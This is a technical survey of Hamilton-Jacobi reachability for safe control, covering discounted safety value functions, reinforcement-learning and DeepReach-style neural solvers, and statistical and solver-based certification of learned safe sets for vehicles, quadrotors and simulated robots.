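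The discounted set is too small for every γ, so it errs on the side of caution. Hsu and colleagues prove that it grows as γ increases and, under mild conditions, approaches the true set as γ approaches 1. They illustrate this with a point that moves steadily upwards past obstacles, and store the values on a grid of 81 by 241 cells. At a low γ the computed set barely extends beyond the target, and it expands towards the true set as γ rises. When they replace the grid with a neural network, the set is still mostly too small but has some errors near the boundary, so the guarantee applies only to the exact fixed point.

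This suggests a cautious way to solve some pure safety problems. If the designer already knows some states from which the system can stay safe forever, those states can serve as the target. For the car, they could be all states at least a metre from the wall with a speed below 1 m/s. Any state that can reach the target without a collision is safe, and discounting can only shrink the computed set. The method misses safe states that cannot reach the target, so it suits a car better than an aircraft that has to keep flying.

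### Values for states and controls

All of these updates contain a maximum over u of V(x′), and finding it requires a model that predicts x′ for every control. Q-learning avoids this by storing a value for each pair of state and control. Q(x, u) is the value of applying u now and the best controls afterwards:

Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }.

The state's value is V(x) = max over u of Q(x, u), and the control that attains the maximum is the safe one. After observing a single step, the program moves Q(x, u) a fraction of the way towards the right-hand side. The reach-avoid update likewise replaces max over u of V(x′) with max over u′ of Q(x′, u′). Hsu and colleagues prove that these updates converge with probability 1 for their reach-avoid version if there are finitely many states and controls, the program keeps trying all of them, and the fractions shrink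 at a suitable rate. The discounted form for Q is still used, for example in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*.

With a disturbance, Q also takes d as an input, and the best next value becomes max over u′ of min over d′ of Q(x′, u′, d′). Rao and colleagues use this form to evaluate the safety of a policy that also has a task. Their joint update adds up task rewards as usual but caps the total at the policy's safety value, after scaling the margin to suit the rewards. This update is a γ-contraction when the safety value is fixed. But the safety value depends on the policy, and a tiny change in the joint values can switch the policy to a different control, so Rao and colleagues don't claim a contraction for the two together. They prove convergence when the safety value is updated faster than the joint value.

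Their update also allows the next state to be random, and averages over it before taking the minimum with g. A positive value therefore no longer guarantees safety. Suppose a control leads to a permanently safe state with value 3 with 90% probability and to failure with value −1 otherwise. The average is 2.6, so the current state can have a high positive value despite a 10% chance of failure. To keep the worst-case guarantee, one has to treat the randomness as a disturbance and take the minimum over it.

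Ganai and colleagues describe an alternative that measures the probability of failure directly. The function φ(x) is 1 in the failure set. Everywhere else, it is the lowest average of φ(x′) that any control can achieve, where x′ is the next state. Starting with φ = 0 outside the failure set and applying this update k times gives the smallest achievable probability of failure within k steps, which is 0.1 in the example. Because φ depends only on whether failure happens, it doesn't measure how close a successful trajectory came to failing.

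## Learning the value function by reinforcement learning

Q-learning with a table stores a separate number for every pair of state and control, so, like a grid, the table becomes too large when there are many state variables. One of the simulated quadrotors that Li and colleagues use has nine state variables, and a table with 81 points per axis would have about 10¹⁷ states before counting any controls. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes x and u and returns an estimate of Q(x, u). A second network, the policy, takes x and returns a control.

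In 2019, Fisac and colleagues trained neural networks to learn safety value functions on tasks that included a simulated running robot with 18 state variables. By 2022, another group's method handled 112 state variables based on laser range readings, according to Ganai and colleagues.

### One training loop

The loop below learns safety alone. The figures in brackets are the settings that Li and colleagues use for their quadrotors and aircraft.

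1. Apply the policy's control, with some randomness, in the simulator. Store the transition (x, u, g(x) and x′) in a memory, the replay buffer.
2. Draw a random batch of stored transitions (512).
3. For each one, compute the target y = (1 − γ)g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q̄(x′, u′) }, where Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the Q network.
4. Adjust the Q network slightly to reduce the squared difference between Q(x, u) and y.
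5. Adjust the policy so that the control it returns at x has a higher Q.
6. Move Q̄ a small part of the way towards Q (0.5%), raise γ a little if the schedule says so, and return to step 1.

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and coasts for 0.1 seconds. It is then 28 metres away, where the exact value is 3. If Q̄ overestimates this as 4, the target at γ = 0.99 is 0.01 × 30 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.26. Only 0.3 of this comes from the measured margin. The rest comes from the network's own estimate for the next state, so the method works only if errors in that estimate shrink during training. Using the slow copy Q̄ helps by keeping the targets from moving immediately with every change to Q.

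Old transitions stay useful after the policy changes because x′ depends on x and u, not on which policy produced u. Other updates, such as the sign-preserving update of El-Hajj and colleagues, can also replace the one above as the target in step 3.

Starting with a low γ and raising it later also gives the measured margin more weight while the network's estimates are still poor. Li and colleagues keep γ at 0.999 instead. With the nine-variable quadrotor's 0.01-second steps, this is equivalent to a game that ends at random after 10 seconds on average, while a training episode lasts at most 5 seconds. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) trains over a limited horizon that grows in stages, so it needs no discount factor.

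### What changes when a network replaces the table

The convergence proof for the discounted update tracks the largest error over all states. It works for a table because each update changes only one entry. A network update changes the values of many states at once, and step 4 reduces the average squared error over a batch, which can fall while the largest error grows. The proof therefore doesn't apply to networks, and training may settle, oscillate or drift. Ganai and colleagues also point to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what the network learned about other states.

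Forgetting is a particular problem for safety. As the policy improves, it has fewer near misses, so the buffer fills with uneventful transitions. If one transition in 10,000 comes from a rare but important region, a batch of 512 contains one about every 20 updates. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* counters this by giving more weight to samples whose estimated value is close to zero. This sharpens the boundary where the network already places it, but a state that cannot avoid failure gets a low weight if its estimated value is wrongly high, so such errors can persist.

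The maximum in step 3 also adds a bias, because it tends to select controls whose values the network overestimates. Suppose eight controls all have a true value of −0.1 and the network's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the eight estimates is then positive about 95% of the time, so the state looks safe even though none of the eight controls avoids failure.

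Searching too few controls can miss the best one and make a safe state look unsafe. Li and colleagues draw one control from the policy, add seven random variations of it and take the best of the eight. They tested different numbers of candidates on the nine-variable quadrotor from 500 starting states. With eight candidates, 2.2% of episodes violated the constraint. No episodes violated it with 32 candidates or with one, and the other settings showed no consistent trend. Zero violations in 500 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

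### Why "model-free" results still depend on a model

Engineers call this kind of learning model-free because the algorithm never uses a formula for f. But if a simulator produces the transitions, its f determines every x′, and a perfectly trained network converges to the value function for that simulator. If the simulated brakes are stronger than the real ones, the network has the same model error as a grid solution computed for the simulated brakes.

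Training on data from the real system avoids the simulator's errors but has other limits. For the emergency avoidance paper, five professional drivers made more than 300 runs toward a stationary obstacle in one type of passenger car. Adding mirrored and shifted copies brought the data to about 4.4 million transitions, and the mirroring assumes that the car handles the same to the left as to the right. The network's six inputs describe the car's motion and the obstacle's position but not road grip, so the network cannot adjust its boundary for roads more slippery than those in the data.

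The data also don't show what would have happened under controls that no driver tried. Taking the maximum over all controls would let unreliable guesses about these into the targets. The paper instead fits V to the controls in the data, weighting errors on the safer ones four times as heavily as errors on the riskier ones. If the data contain two equally common controls with values of 1 and 5, V becomes 4.2, which is close to the better control's value and doesn't depend on guesses about untried controls.

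Another gap is that the paper's equations assume the worst disturbance, but its training target uses the next state that the car recorded. The learned value therefore reflects the bumps and patches of ice that the drivers met, and doesn't guarantee anything about worse ones. The paper leaves unfamiliar manoeuvres and conditions to future work.

### Safety as a constraint on the task

The usual way to enforce a limit on average cost is to train the policy to maximise its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it while the average cost is below.

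The emergency avoidance paper keeps this scheme but changes the cost. The cost is zero wherever the learned V is positive and rises towards 1 as V falls below zero, so the policy incurs a cost when it enters a state it can't escape from, before any collision. The paper trained the policy in simulation and compared it with one whose cost measured only the current violation. Over ten random seeds, neither policy hit the obstacle, but the one with the reachability cost completed the manoeuvre every time and the other only 70% of the time. The constraint is still on an average, so the scheme permits some time in states with negative V.

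Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, applies a constraint to each state instead. Where safety is possible, the policy should earn as much reward as it can while keeping V from going negative. Where it isn't, the policy should make the worst violation as small as possible. Nobody knows in advance which states are which, so the method learns a multiplier λ(x) for every state and has the policy maximise

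J(x) + λ(x)V(x),

where J is the value of the task and V the safety value of the current policy. Training raises λ(x) where V is negative and lowers it, though never below zero, where V is positive. In a state that no policy can make safe, λ(x) keeps growing until the reward hardly matters.

The three parts must learn at different speeds. The value networks learn fastest, so that they describe the current policy rather than an old one. The policy learns more slowly, and λ changes slowest, so that λ rises permanently only where no policy has stayed safe. Ganai and colleagues explain that, if the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and their ratios tend to zero, the method converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. No small change would improve such a policy, but a very different one might be better.

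The method also has a weakness in states that are already unsafe, because V records only the worst violation. If a violation of depth 2 is certain, later violations of depth 1 do not change V, however many there are. A policy that maximises V may therefore never return to safety. RESPO (Ganai et al., 2023) instead minimises the total cost in such states, and this total stays finite only if the violations end. It also allows random dynamics, and weights the reward by the estimated probability that the state is safe and the cost by the estimated probability that it is unsafe.

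### Different objectives for safe and unsafe states

Another approach drops the multiplier and uses the learned safety value to choose the objective in each state. FISOR (2024) does this with a fixed data set. It imitates the recorded controls, with weights that depend on whether the state is feasible, meaning that some policy can keep the system safe from there. In feasible states the weights favour safe controls with high reward, and in other states they favour the controls with the smallest violation.

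FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a control in several steps. If a quadrotor can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a diffusion policy can put some probability on each side and little in between. A policy that outputs a bell curve around one control must either favor one side or spread across both, and if it spreads across both, its most likely control points straight at the obstacle.

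Safe Score Matching, which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026, trains a diffusion policy while it interacts with a simulator. Besides the safety network Q, it trains a network for the task reward. For each control that it considers, the method applies one of these rules:

- If the state and the control both look safe, push the control towards higher reward.
- If the state looks unsafe, push the control towards higher Q.
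- If the state looks safe but the control does not, push the control towards higher Q as well.

The derivation assigns no push in the last case, because the ideal policy never picks such a control, but the implementation for the quadrotors and the aircraft adds a push. The trained policy produces a control in five denoising steps.

Li and colleagues prove that, with fixed, exact value networks, the ideal policy in feasible states gives unsafe controls zero probability and safe controls a probability that increases with reward. They also prove that if Q is never wrong by more than ε, then requiring Q ≥ ε instead of Q ≥ 0 ensures that every control that meets the threshold is safe. But they have no way to establish ε for a trained network, and their experiments use a threshold of zero. They call learning an accurate safety value from constantly changing data an open challenge.

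The table shows their results for two simulated robots that earn reward while staying under a speed limit. Violations are steps over the limit in a 1,000-step episode, averaged over five training runs. CAL and ALGD limit the average number of violations to 25, and ALGD also uses a diffusion policy. RAC is a version of reachability-constrained reinforcement learning.

| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah violations | Swimmer reward | Swimmer violations |
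|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 2,754 | 0.0 | 45 | 0.5 |
| RESPO | 2,323 | 8.4 | 37 | 8.4 |
| RAC | 5,014 | 391.7 | 75 | 14.5 |
| CAL | 2,631 | 28.3 | 31 | 27.9 |
| ALGD | 2,695 | 42.0 | 49 | 6.5 |

RAC's average on HalfCheetah combines two very different outcomes. In two of the five runs, the multiplier fell to about zero, and the policy then broke the limit at almost every step. The convergence proof does not rule this out, because it relies on ideal step sizes and on value estimates that stay accurate as the policy changes.

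Safe Score Matching has far fewer violations than the average-cost methods, and on HalfCheetah it earns at least as much reward. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAL, because its 28.3 violations are close to the 25 that its limit allows. A navigation task with a simulated car is a better test, because Li and colleagues also set the average-cost limit to zero. On that task, a diffusion policy with a multiplier earned a reward of 36.3 with a cost of 1.27, compared with 36.1 and 1.00 for Safe Score Matching. A Gaussian policy with a multiplier earned 29.0 with a cost of 5.67. Most of the improvement on this task seems to come from the diffusion policy, and the reachability value adds relatively little. About 6% of Safe Score Matching's episodes still contained a violation.

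Li and colleagues also checked the safety predictions on the quadrotors and a simulated F-16. They used each method to label starting states as safe or unsafe, then ran that method's policy to see whether it stayed safe. In every task, CAL wrongly labelled more states as safe than any other method did. Safe Score Matching had the most reliable "safe" labels on the larger quadrotor and the F-16, but on the smaller quadrotor, RESPO's were more reliable and covered more states. This test cannot distinguish an inaccurate value function from a bad policy, because a "safe" label counts as wrong whenever the method's own policy fails, even if a better policy could have stayed safe.

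### One value for task and safety

Rao and colleagues (October 2026) combine the two objectives in one value function. Let Q_π be the safety value of the current policy π, r the reward, which is never negative, and K a number that converts the margin into units of reward. Leaving out the disturbance, the joint value M satisfies

M(x, u) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K g(x) } + γ min{ r + max over u′ of M(x′, u′), K Q_π(x, u) }.

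When neither cap is low enough to take effect, this reduces to r + γ max M(x′, u′), the ordinary Bellman equation for rewards. If a control leads to failure, Q_π is negative, and with a large K the second cap makes M negative regardless of the control's reward. The policy picks the control with the highest M, so it needs neither a multiplier nor a separate filter.

K also has to be large because a small K would let the caps reduce the rewards of safe controls. Rao and colleagues show that K = (2 − γ)r_max / ((1 − γ)δ) is enough, where r_max is the largest reward per step and δ is the lowest safety value that any of the safe policies reaches. With r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.5 metres, K is 202. With δ = 0.05 metres, it is 2,020. K must therefore be very large if safe policies pass very close to the boundary, which can make training numerically unstable. In practice, Rao and colleagues tune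 K by hand and set it as high as they can.

To keep Q_π up to date as the policy changes, the method updates the safety value with larger steps than it uses for M. The ratio of M's step size to the safety value's goes to zero.

For finite tables, Rao and colleagues prove that the learned policy converges to the highest return that any always-safe policy can earn. The proof makes the demanding assumption that learning ends up close to a set of values that rank every safe control above every unsafe one. Any values that close already pick a safe control in every state where one exists. The theorem therefore shows that learning stays safe once it has a safe policy and goes on to improve the return, but not that it finds a safe policy from a random start.

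The proof also assumes that Q_π is clearly negative for every control that leaves the safe set. Discounting can break this assumption, as with the doomed state that had a value of +0.536 at γ = 0.8, so γ must be high enough for the assumption to hold. The result covers the learned policy, but not exploration during training. According to the paper, safety during training would need a safe starting policy and a safe way to explore.

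For larger problems, they replace the tables with networks and call the method JointSAC. They tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks in which a trained opponent disturbed the robot, using five training runs and 300 test episodes for each. The baselines were a safety filter and three average-cost methods, this time with a cost limit of zero. Of these three, PPO-Lag and SAC-Lag use a multiplier, while PCPO corrects each policy update to respect the limit. The table gives the return and cost per episode for four of the tasks.

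| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PCPO | PPO-Lag | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,374 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 | 755 / 0.40 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 850 / 0.01 | 3,963 / 0.25 | 701 / 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit (v1) | 2,238 / 0.00 | 1,152 / 0.00 | 422 / 0.00 | 2,296 / 0.36 | 1,687 / 0.47 |
| Ant, speed limit (v0) | 941 / 0.00 | 674 / 0.05 | −1,510 / 0.04 | 113 / 0.89 | 1,252 / 0.12 |

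JointSAC had the highest return in six of the 11 tasks. In four of the other five, the methods with higher returns also violated the constraint more often, and in the fifth, balancing a pendulum, the difference was negligible. The safety filter was nearly as safe as JointSAC in most tasks but had a lower return in ten of the 11. Its task policy had learned without regard to safety, so the filter repeatedly had to override it near the boundary.

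These results are stronger evidence against average-cost limits than the speed-limit results of Li and colleagues, because here the baselines also aimed for zero violations. They don't show whether JointSAC is better than Safe Score Matching, which was not compared with any other method in its tests. JointSAC's highest average cost was small but not zero, at 0.03 per episode on Hopper, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee for the tabular case does not extend to neural networks.

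## Neural networks trained on the equation, and how their errors are bounded

Reinforcement learning fits a network to sampled transitions. If the designer has a formula for the dynamics, the network can learn from the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself. Bansal and Tomlin (2020) used this approach in *DeepReach* on problems with up to ten state variables, too many for a grid-based solver.

### Training on the residual

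A DeepReach network takes a state x and a time remaining τ and returns an estimate V̂(x, τ). A network is a chain of simple functions, so the chain rule gives its exact slopes with respect to every input. Software does this automatically, without comparing neighbouring grid points. Putting the slopes into the left side of the equation gives the residual:

R(x, τ) = max{ ∂V̂/∂τ − H(x, ∇V̂), V̂ − g }.

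The exact value function has R = 0 wherever it is smooth. Training samples random states and times and adjusts the network to reduce |R| at those points.

For the braking car at 30 metres and 20 m/s, with one second remaining and a = 8 m/s², the exact value is 14. Suppose the network gives this value and the right gradient, (1, −1), but a time slope of −10. Then H = −20 + 8 = −12, and the residual is −10 + 12 = 2 m/s. The estimate falls too slowly as the horizon grows, so training pushes the time slope towards −12. Computing the residual doesn't require correct values of V, but the residual alone doesn't determine V, because a constant such as V = −10 also satisfies the equation. Bansal and Tomlin therefore add a penalty wherever V̂ differs from g at τ = 0.

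The network's gradient needs to be accurate because it appears in the equation and the safe control depends on it. Commonly used ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their gradients jump from one piece to the next. DeepReach uses sine units, which have smooth gradients. On Air3D, the two-vehicle test problem, networks with ReLU and other common units had squared errors about ten times as large as DeepReach's.

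The DeepReach network for Air3D had three layers of 512 units and trained for 16 hours on one GPU. It misclassified 0.43% of the volume. Bansal and Tomlin then described the same two vehicles with six variables instead of three. Training took 17 hours and the accuracy barely changed, whereas a grid would have needed the square of the original number of cells. They conclude that the computation required depends on how complicated V is and not directly on the number of variables, though they don't expect the method to avoid the curse of dimensionality in general.

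A nine-variable problem with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours. The network found states from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. Analyzing each pair separately misses these states. Bansal and Tomlin also warned that the network will inevitably make errors, which makes it difficult to guarantee safety.

### Boundary values, time and labels

The penalty at τ = 0 competes with the residual, and someone has to choose the balance. Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the penalty by building the boundary condition into the value function. A simple form is

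V̂(x, τ) = g(x) + τ N(x, τ),

where N is the network's output. At τ = 0 this equals g whatever the network does, so training only has to reduce the residual.

Training also begins with τ near zero and gradually widens the range to the full horizon, because the value for a longer time depends on the values for shorter times. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) found that without this gradual widening they could not verify any safe set for a quadrotor or a racing car.

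Even with both changes, training can produce a function that has a low loss but is badly wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore add approximate values of V as labels, computed by model predictive control (MPC), a method that plans by simulating possible controls. From a given state, their program tries 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the one with the largest minimum margin, and repeats this ten times. The minimum margin of the final sequence becomes the label. Because V is the best score any controls can achieve, the label can be too low but not too high, apart from the error of simulating in 0.02-second steps.

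Long sequences are hard to optimise this way. So each time training extends the horizon by 0.2 seconds, the program computes new labels from short simulations, using the network's value at the end of each one. These labels can be too high because the network's value can be too high. A final stage of training penalises the network 100 times as heavily when it marks a state as safe but the label is negative.

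The table shows how much of the safe set remained after it was corrected using simulated runs, a step explained below. The first three rows are percentages of the state space, and the last is a percentage of the exact set. In the table, "DeepReach" includes the exact boundary condition.

| System | State variables | DeepReach | MPC labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a control gain | 0 | 0 | 24.6 |
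| Racing car | 7 | 0 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3 | 43.0 | 93.7 |
| Publisher-subscriber network | 40 | 38.2 | not tested | 97.1 |

The drone only has to avoid the floor and the ceiling, and its exact safe set covers 26.2% of the space. DeepReach still failed on it completely, so having few variables does not make training reliable. Labeling was fast here, taking about a second for 300 starting states. Feng and colleagues leave disturbances and uncertain dynamics to future work.

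*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* does not use the value function's gradients. For each control input, it simulates one step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit, then compares the values of the two next states. It trains a separate network for each segment of the time horizon and freezes it before training on longer times. On a quadrotor that had to fly through a gate, it verified a safe set covering 3.65% of the state space, while the method with MPC labels verified none. The figure is small partly because failure was already unavoidable from most of the random starting states.

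### Why a small average residual is not enough

The trolley without brakes shows that a network can have a low loss and still label many unsafe states as safe. The true value is p − τ, where p is the distance to the wall, and the false solution is W = p − min{τ, |y|}, where y is the sideways position. W satisfies the equation everywhere except at its kinks, and the harmful one is a ridge along y = 0.

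A smooth network would round off the ridge, say over a strip 2 centimetres wide in a training area 10 metres wide. The residual reaches 1 m/s in the middle of the strip and is zero outside it, so its average over the area is about 0.001 m/s. Yet with one second remaining, every trolley within a metre of the wall will hit it, and W marks a tenth of these states as safe.

The strip is tiny, but the controller steers the trolley into it. The gradient of W points towards the ridge, so the supposedly safe control moves the trolley sideways to y = 0 and keeps it there. The error at a state accumulates from the residuals along the trajectory, and this trajectory stays where the residual is large.

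*Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that, when there is no disturbance, a continuous function that equals g at τ = 0 and satisfies the equation almost everywhere is never below V. Any such error is therefore an overestimate of V, which is the dangerous direction.

A bound on the largest residual would be enough to bound the network's error. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that the network converges to the exact solution at every state if its worst-case loss goes to zero. For a smooth network with the exact boundary condition, if |R| is at most ε everywhere that trajectories can go, then V̂ differs from V by at most ε(1 + τ), because the error grows by at most ε per second. But random samples can only estimate an average, so they cannot show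 that the largest residual is small.

A small average error in the value has the same weakness. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* measured a mean squared error of 0.007 for the method with MPC labels on the 40-variable network, where the task was to reach a target. The method still marked 2.6% of the states that could not reach the target as able to reach it.

### Correcting the boundary with simulated runs

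A learned value function V̂ also supplies a controller, which can be used to test the claimed safe set. In *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, Lin and Bansal (2022) simulate the system from a given state under this controller and record the smallest margin. Since the true value V is the best margin any controller can achieve, a run that avoids failure proves that its starting state is safe, even if V̂ is inaccurate. A failed run may only mean that the controller is poor, but the method cautiously counts the state as unsafe.

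Let δ be the highest V̂ of any state whose run fails. Every state with V̂ > δ is then safe. Nobody can simulate every state, so Lin and Bansal estimate δ by scenario optimisation, which replaces infinitely many conditions with a random sample of them:

1. Draw N random states from those above the current threshold. At the start there is no threshold.
2. Simulate a run from each.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest V̂ among the failures and return to step 1 with new states.
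4. If none fails, stop.

If N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), then with probability at least 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the remaining states are unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, the smallest sufficient N is 75,683.

If more than a fraction ε of the states above the threshold led to failure, the chance that N new runs all succeed would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. For these numbers that is about 10⁻³³, so the formula requires more samples than this argument does. The method works in high dimensions because the bound does not depend on the number of state variables.

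Lin and Bansal first tested the method on a car that must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.25 metres, using a network they had deliberately stopped training early. The correction δ was 0.37 metres, more than the obstacle's radius. Most of the errors occurred near one heading, but the correction raised the threshold for every heading. When they trained another network to predict where the errors were and corrected ten groups of states separately, the safe set grew by 35%. For a fully trained network, δ was −0.0016, which meant the network had been slightly too cautious, so the method enlarged its safe set.

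On a nine-variable problem with three cars, the correction removed 26% of the claimed safe set. A further million runs from the remaining states gave a failure rate of 5 in a million, far below the bound of 1 in 1,000.

A single failure with a high V̂ can force a large correction. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, allows some outliers in exchange for a weaker guarantee. Conformal prediction uses the errors on a random sample of states to bound the error on a new state from the same distribution. The paper proves that its conformal method and its outlier-tolerant version of scenario optimisation reduce to one another.

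Tolerating outliers weakens the guarantee by an amount that is easy to calculate if the threshold is fixed in advance. If 10,000 runs all succeed, the failure rate is below about 0.23% with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. If ten fail, the bound rises to about 0.47%, but the safe set stays the same size.

Both methods assume that the test states come from the same distribution as the states the guarantee covers, usually a uniform one. They also need a simulation that represents the worst case. Lin and Bansal's 2022 tests had no disturbance. If they had included one, staying safe against the simulated disturbance would not prove that the controller could stay safe against a worse one.

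### What "99% of states" leaves open

A guarantee of this kind allows failures inside the certified set. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* tested two cars that had to pass each other beside a stranded vehicle. It certified the whole set of typical starting states, with a failure rate of at most 1% and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. In 100,000 runs from that set, 286 failed (0.29%), which is within the certified limit.

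The percentage also refers to randomly drawn states, and a robot doesn't visit states at random. A safety filter takes over near the boundary, where a small error in V̂ is most likely to change its sign. If the layer where the filter acts makes up 1% of the certified set, and 0.1% of the set is unsafe and lies entirely in this layer, then one in ten states in the layer is unsafe. A task controller that keeps steering the robot towards the boundary would often bring it into these unsafe states.

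Raising the confidence, for example by changing β from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁶, makes an unlucky sample less likely, but ε still sets how many unsafe states may remain. To guarantee that none remain, a method has to cover the states between the samples as well.

### Covering the states between the samples

One way to do this is to use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. Suppose that, for the same control, the dynamics at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Then two trajectories that start a distance r apart and receive the same controls are never more than r e^(Lτ) apart. When g is a distance, it changes by no more than the state does. So if a run with no disturbance keeps a margin of at least m, every starting state closer than m e^(−Lτ) to that run's starting state is safe too.

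With L = 2 per second, a one-second horizon and a margin of 0.5, each run certifies a ball of radius 0.068. Covering a box with sides of length 5 takes about 260,000 runs in three dimensions and about 570 billion in six. The balls shrink to nothing as the margin m approaches zero near the boundary, so a thin layer always remains uncertified. The guarantee holds everywhere inside the balls if L is valid, but overestimating L makes the balls smaller.

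Another way is to bound the residual everywhere and convert it into a bound on the value. Let T be a discounted Bellman update with fixed point V*, and let V̂ be the learned function. Write ‖·‖ for the largest absolute value over all states. Suppose that one update changes V̂ by at most ς anywhere, so that ‖TV̂ − V̂‖ ≤ ς. Since TV* = V*,

‖V̂ − V*‖ ≤ ‖V̂ − TV̂‖ + ‖TV̂ − TV*‖ ≤ ς + γ‖V̂ − V*‖.

The last step uses the contraction property. Moving the final term to the left gives

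‖V̂ − V*‖ ≤ ς / (1 − γ).

This bound also determines when repeated updates can stop. It limits the error relative to V*, the fixed point of the discounted update, not the true V. A safety certificate would therefore have to add the bias of V*, which was 2.1 metres for the braking car at γ = 0.99.

Solanki and colleagues (February 2026) avoid the bias by using their travel-cost value, which has the right sign at every γ. It is negative if failure is unavoidable and zero otherwise. Given an error bound ε, they enclose the backward reachable tube between two sets:

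{ V̂ < −ε } ⊆ tube ⊆ { V̂ ≤ ε }.

If V̂ is below −ε, the true value must be negative. If V̂ is above ε, the true value must be positive, so the state cannot be in the tube. States with V̂ between −ε and ε remain undecided.

For the travel cost, however, the outer set is always the entire region, because the true value is never above zero and so V̂ is never above ε. The certificate can therefore prove that a state is doomed, but it cannot prove that any state is safe, however small ε is. A value that keeps the margin would avoid this problem but would have the bias.

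### Exhaustive checking with a solver

To show that a residual is small everywhere, Solanki and colleagues use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that determines whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula. The solver searches the region for a state where the residual exceeds the bound. If it proves that there is none, the bound holds throughout the region, not just at sampled states. If it finds a candidate, they can add that state to the training data, but repeated training isn't guaranteed to produce a network that passes the check.

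The solver needs explicit formulas for the dynamics, the network and the best control. There are two ways to bound the network's error. One checks the Bellman residual and divides it by 1 − γ. The other checks the residual of the continuous-time equation and divides it by the discount rate λ, where γ = e^(−λσ) for a step of σ seconds. For short steps, both give about the same bound, since the Bellman residual is about σ times the continuous-time residual and 1 − γ is about λσ. An earlier method, Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe), similarly converts a bounded loss into enclosures for DeepReach networks.

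The demonstration uses a double integrator, a mass that moves along a line with an acceleration the controller chooses between −1 and 1. The goal is to bring the mass within 0.5 of the origin. The sign is reversed here, so a positive value means that the mass can reach the target, and the exact value lies between 0 and 0.5. The network had two layers of 40 sine units. Using the continuous-time route, the solver dReal proved that the residual never exceeds 0.1 for positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5. Because λ = 1, the value error is also at most 0.1.

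That is a fifth of the value's range. A mass at rest at position 2.5 needs at least two seconds to reach the target, so its true value is at most 0.5e^(−2), or about 0.07, which is below the error bound. An accurate network therefore leaves this state undecided. The mass can in fact reach the target from anywhere if it has unlimited time, so the experiment tests the checking procedure more than the enclosures.

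Bounding the value error from the residual also requires a condition that the theorem for the continuous-time route omits. Suppose a state drifts right at 1 m/s and there is no target ahead, so its true value is zero. With λ = 1, the function V̂ = c eˣ has zero residual for every c. On the whole line, any nonzero c is ruled out because V̂ would grow without limit, but on a finite interval nothing rules it out. The value inside a box can depend on what happens after a trajectory leaves, which the residual inside doesn't determine, and a fast-moving mass near the edge of this box cannot avoid leaving it. The Bellman route does assume that states stay in the region for each step. A numerical solution on the same box differed from the network by only about 0.01, so the network is probably accurate, but a full proof would also have to bound the error at the edges.

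The double integrator has two state variables, and the network trained on it is very small. The DeepReach networks above have hundreds of units per layer and are trained on systems with up to 40 state variables. Their published guarantees are statistical.

### Learning from the cautious side

Each of these certificates applies to only one failure set, but a warehouse robot meets a new arrangement of obstacles every day. Jang and Xiao (November 2026) train a single network for all arrangements and try to make its remaining errors conservative, since there is no time to verify each new scene.

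The method first limits which obstacles the network needs as input. Capping the margin at a constant c doesn't change its sign, so the safe set stays the same. A robot with top speed v can travel at most vτ in the remaining time τ, so an obstacle further away than vτ + c stays more than c away and cannot affect the capped value. For the simulated car, with a speed of 0.6 m/s, a one-second horizon and a cap of 0.2 metres, the network needs only the obstacles within 0.8 metres. It takes up to six discs as input. If there are more, the program replaces pairs of discs with larger ones that cover both, which can only lower the value.

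The training objective is also one-sided. Suppose a function W never exceeds g and satisfies

H(x, ∇W) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0

wherever it marks a state as safe. The left side is the rate at which W changes along the trajectory under the control that W recommends. W therefore never falls along the way, and since the margin is at least W, the robot stays out of the failure set. Every state that W marks as safe really is safe.

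Jang and Xiao build the condition W ≤ g into the network's output, up to a small smoothing error, by subtracting a non-negative amount from the margin. They then train W to be as large as possible, with a penalty wherever the inequality fails. Because the network's input is only a small window, the program can search the possible windows for the worst violations and train on them. On two million windows not used in training, this search reduced the share with violations from 0.22% to 0.08%. Some violations remain, so they do not claim a formal guarantee.

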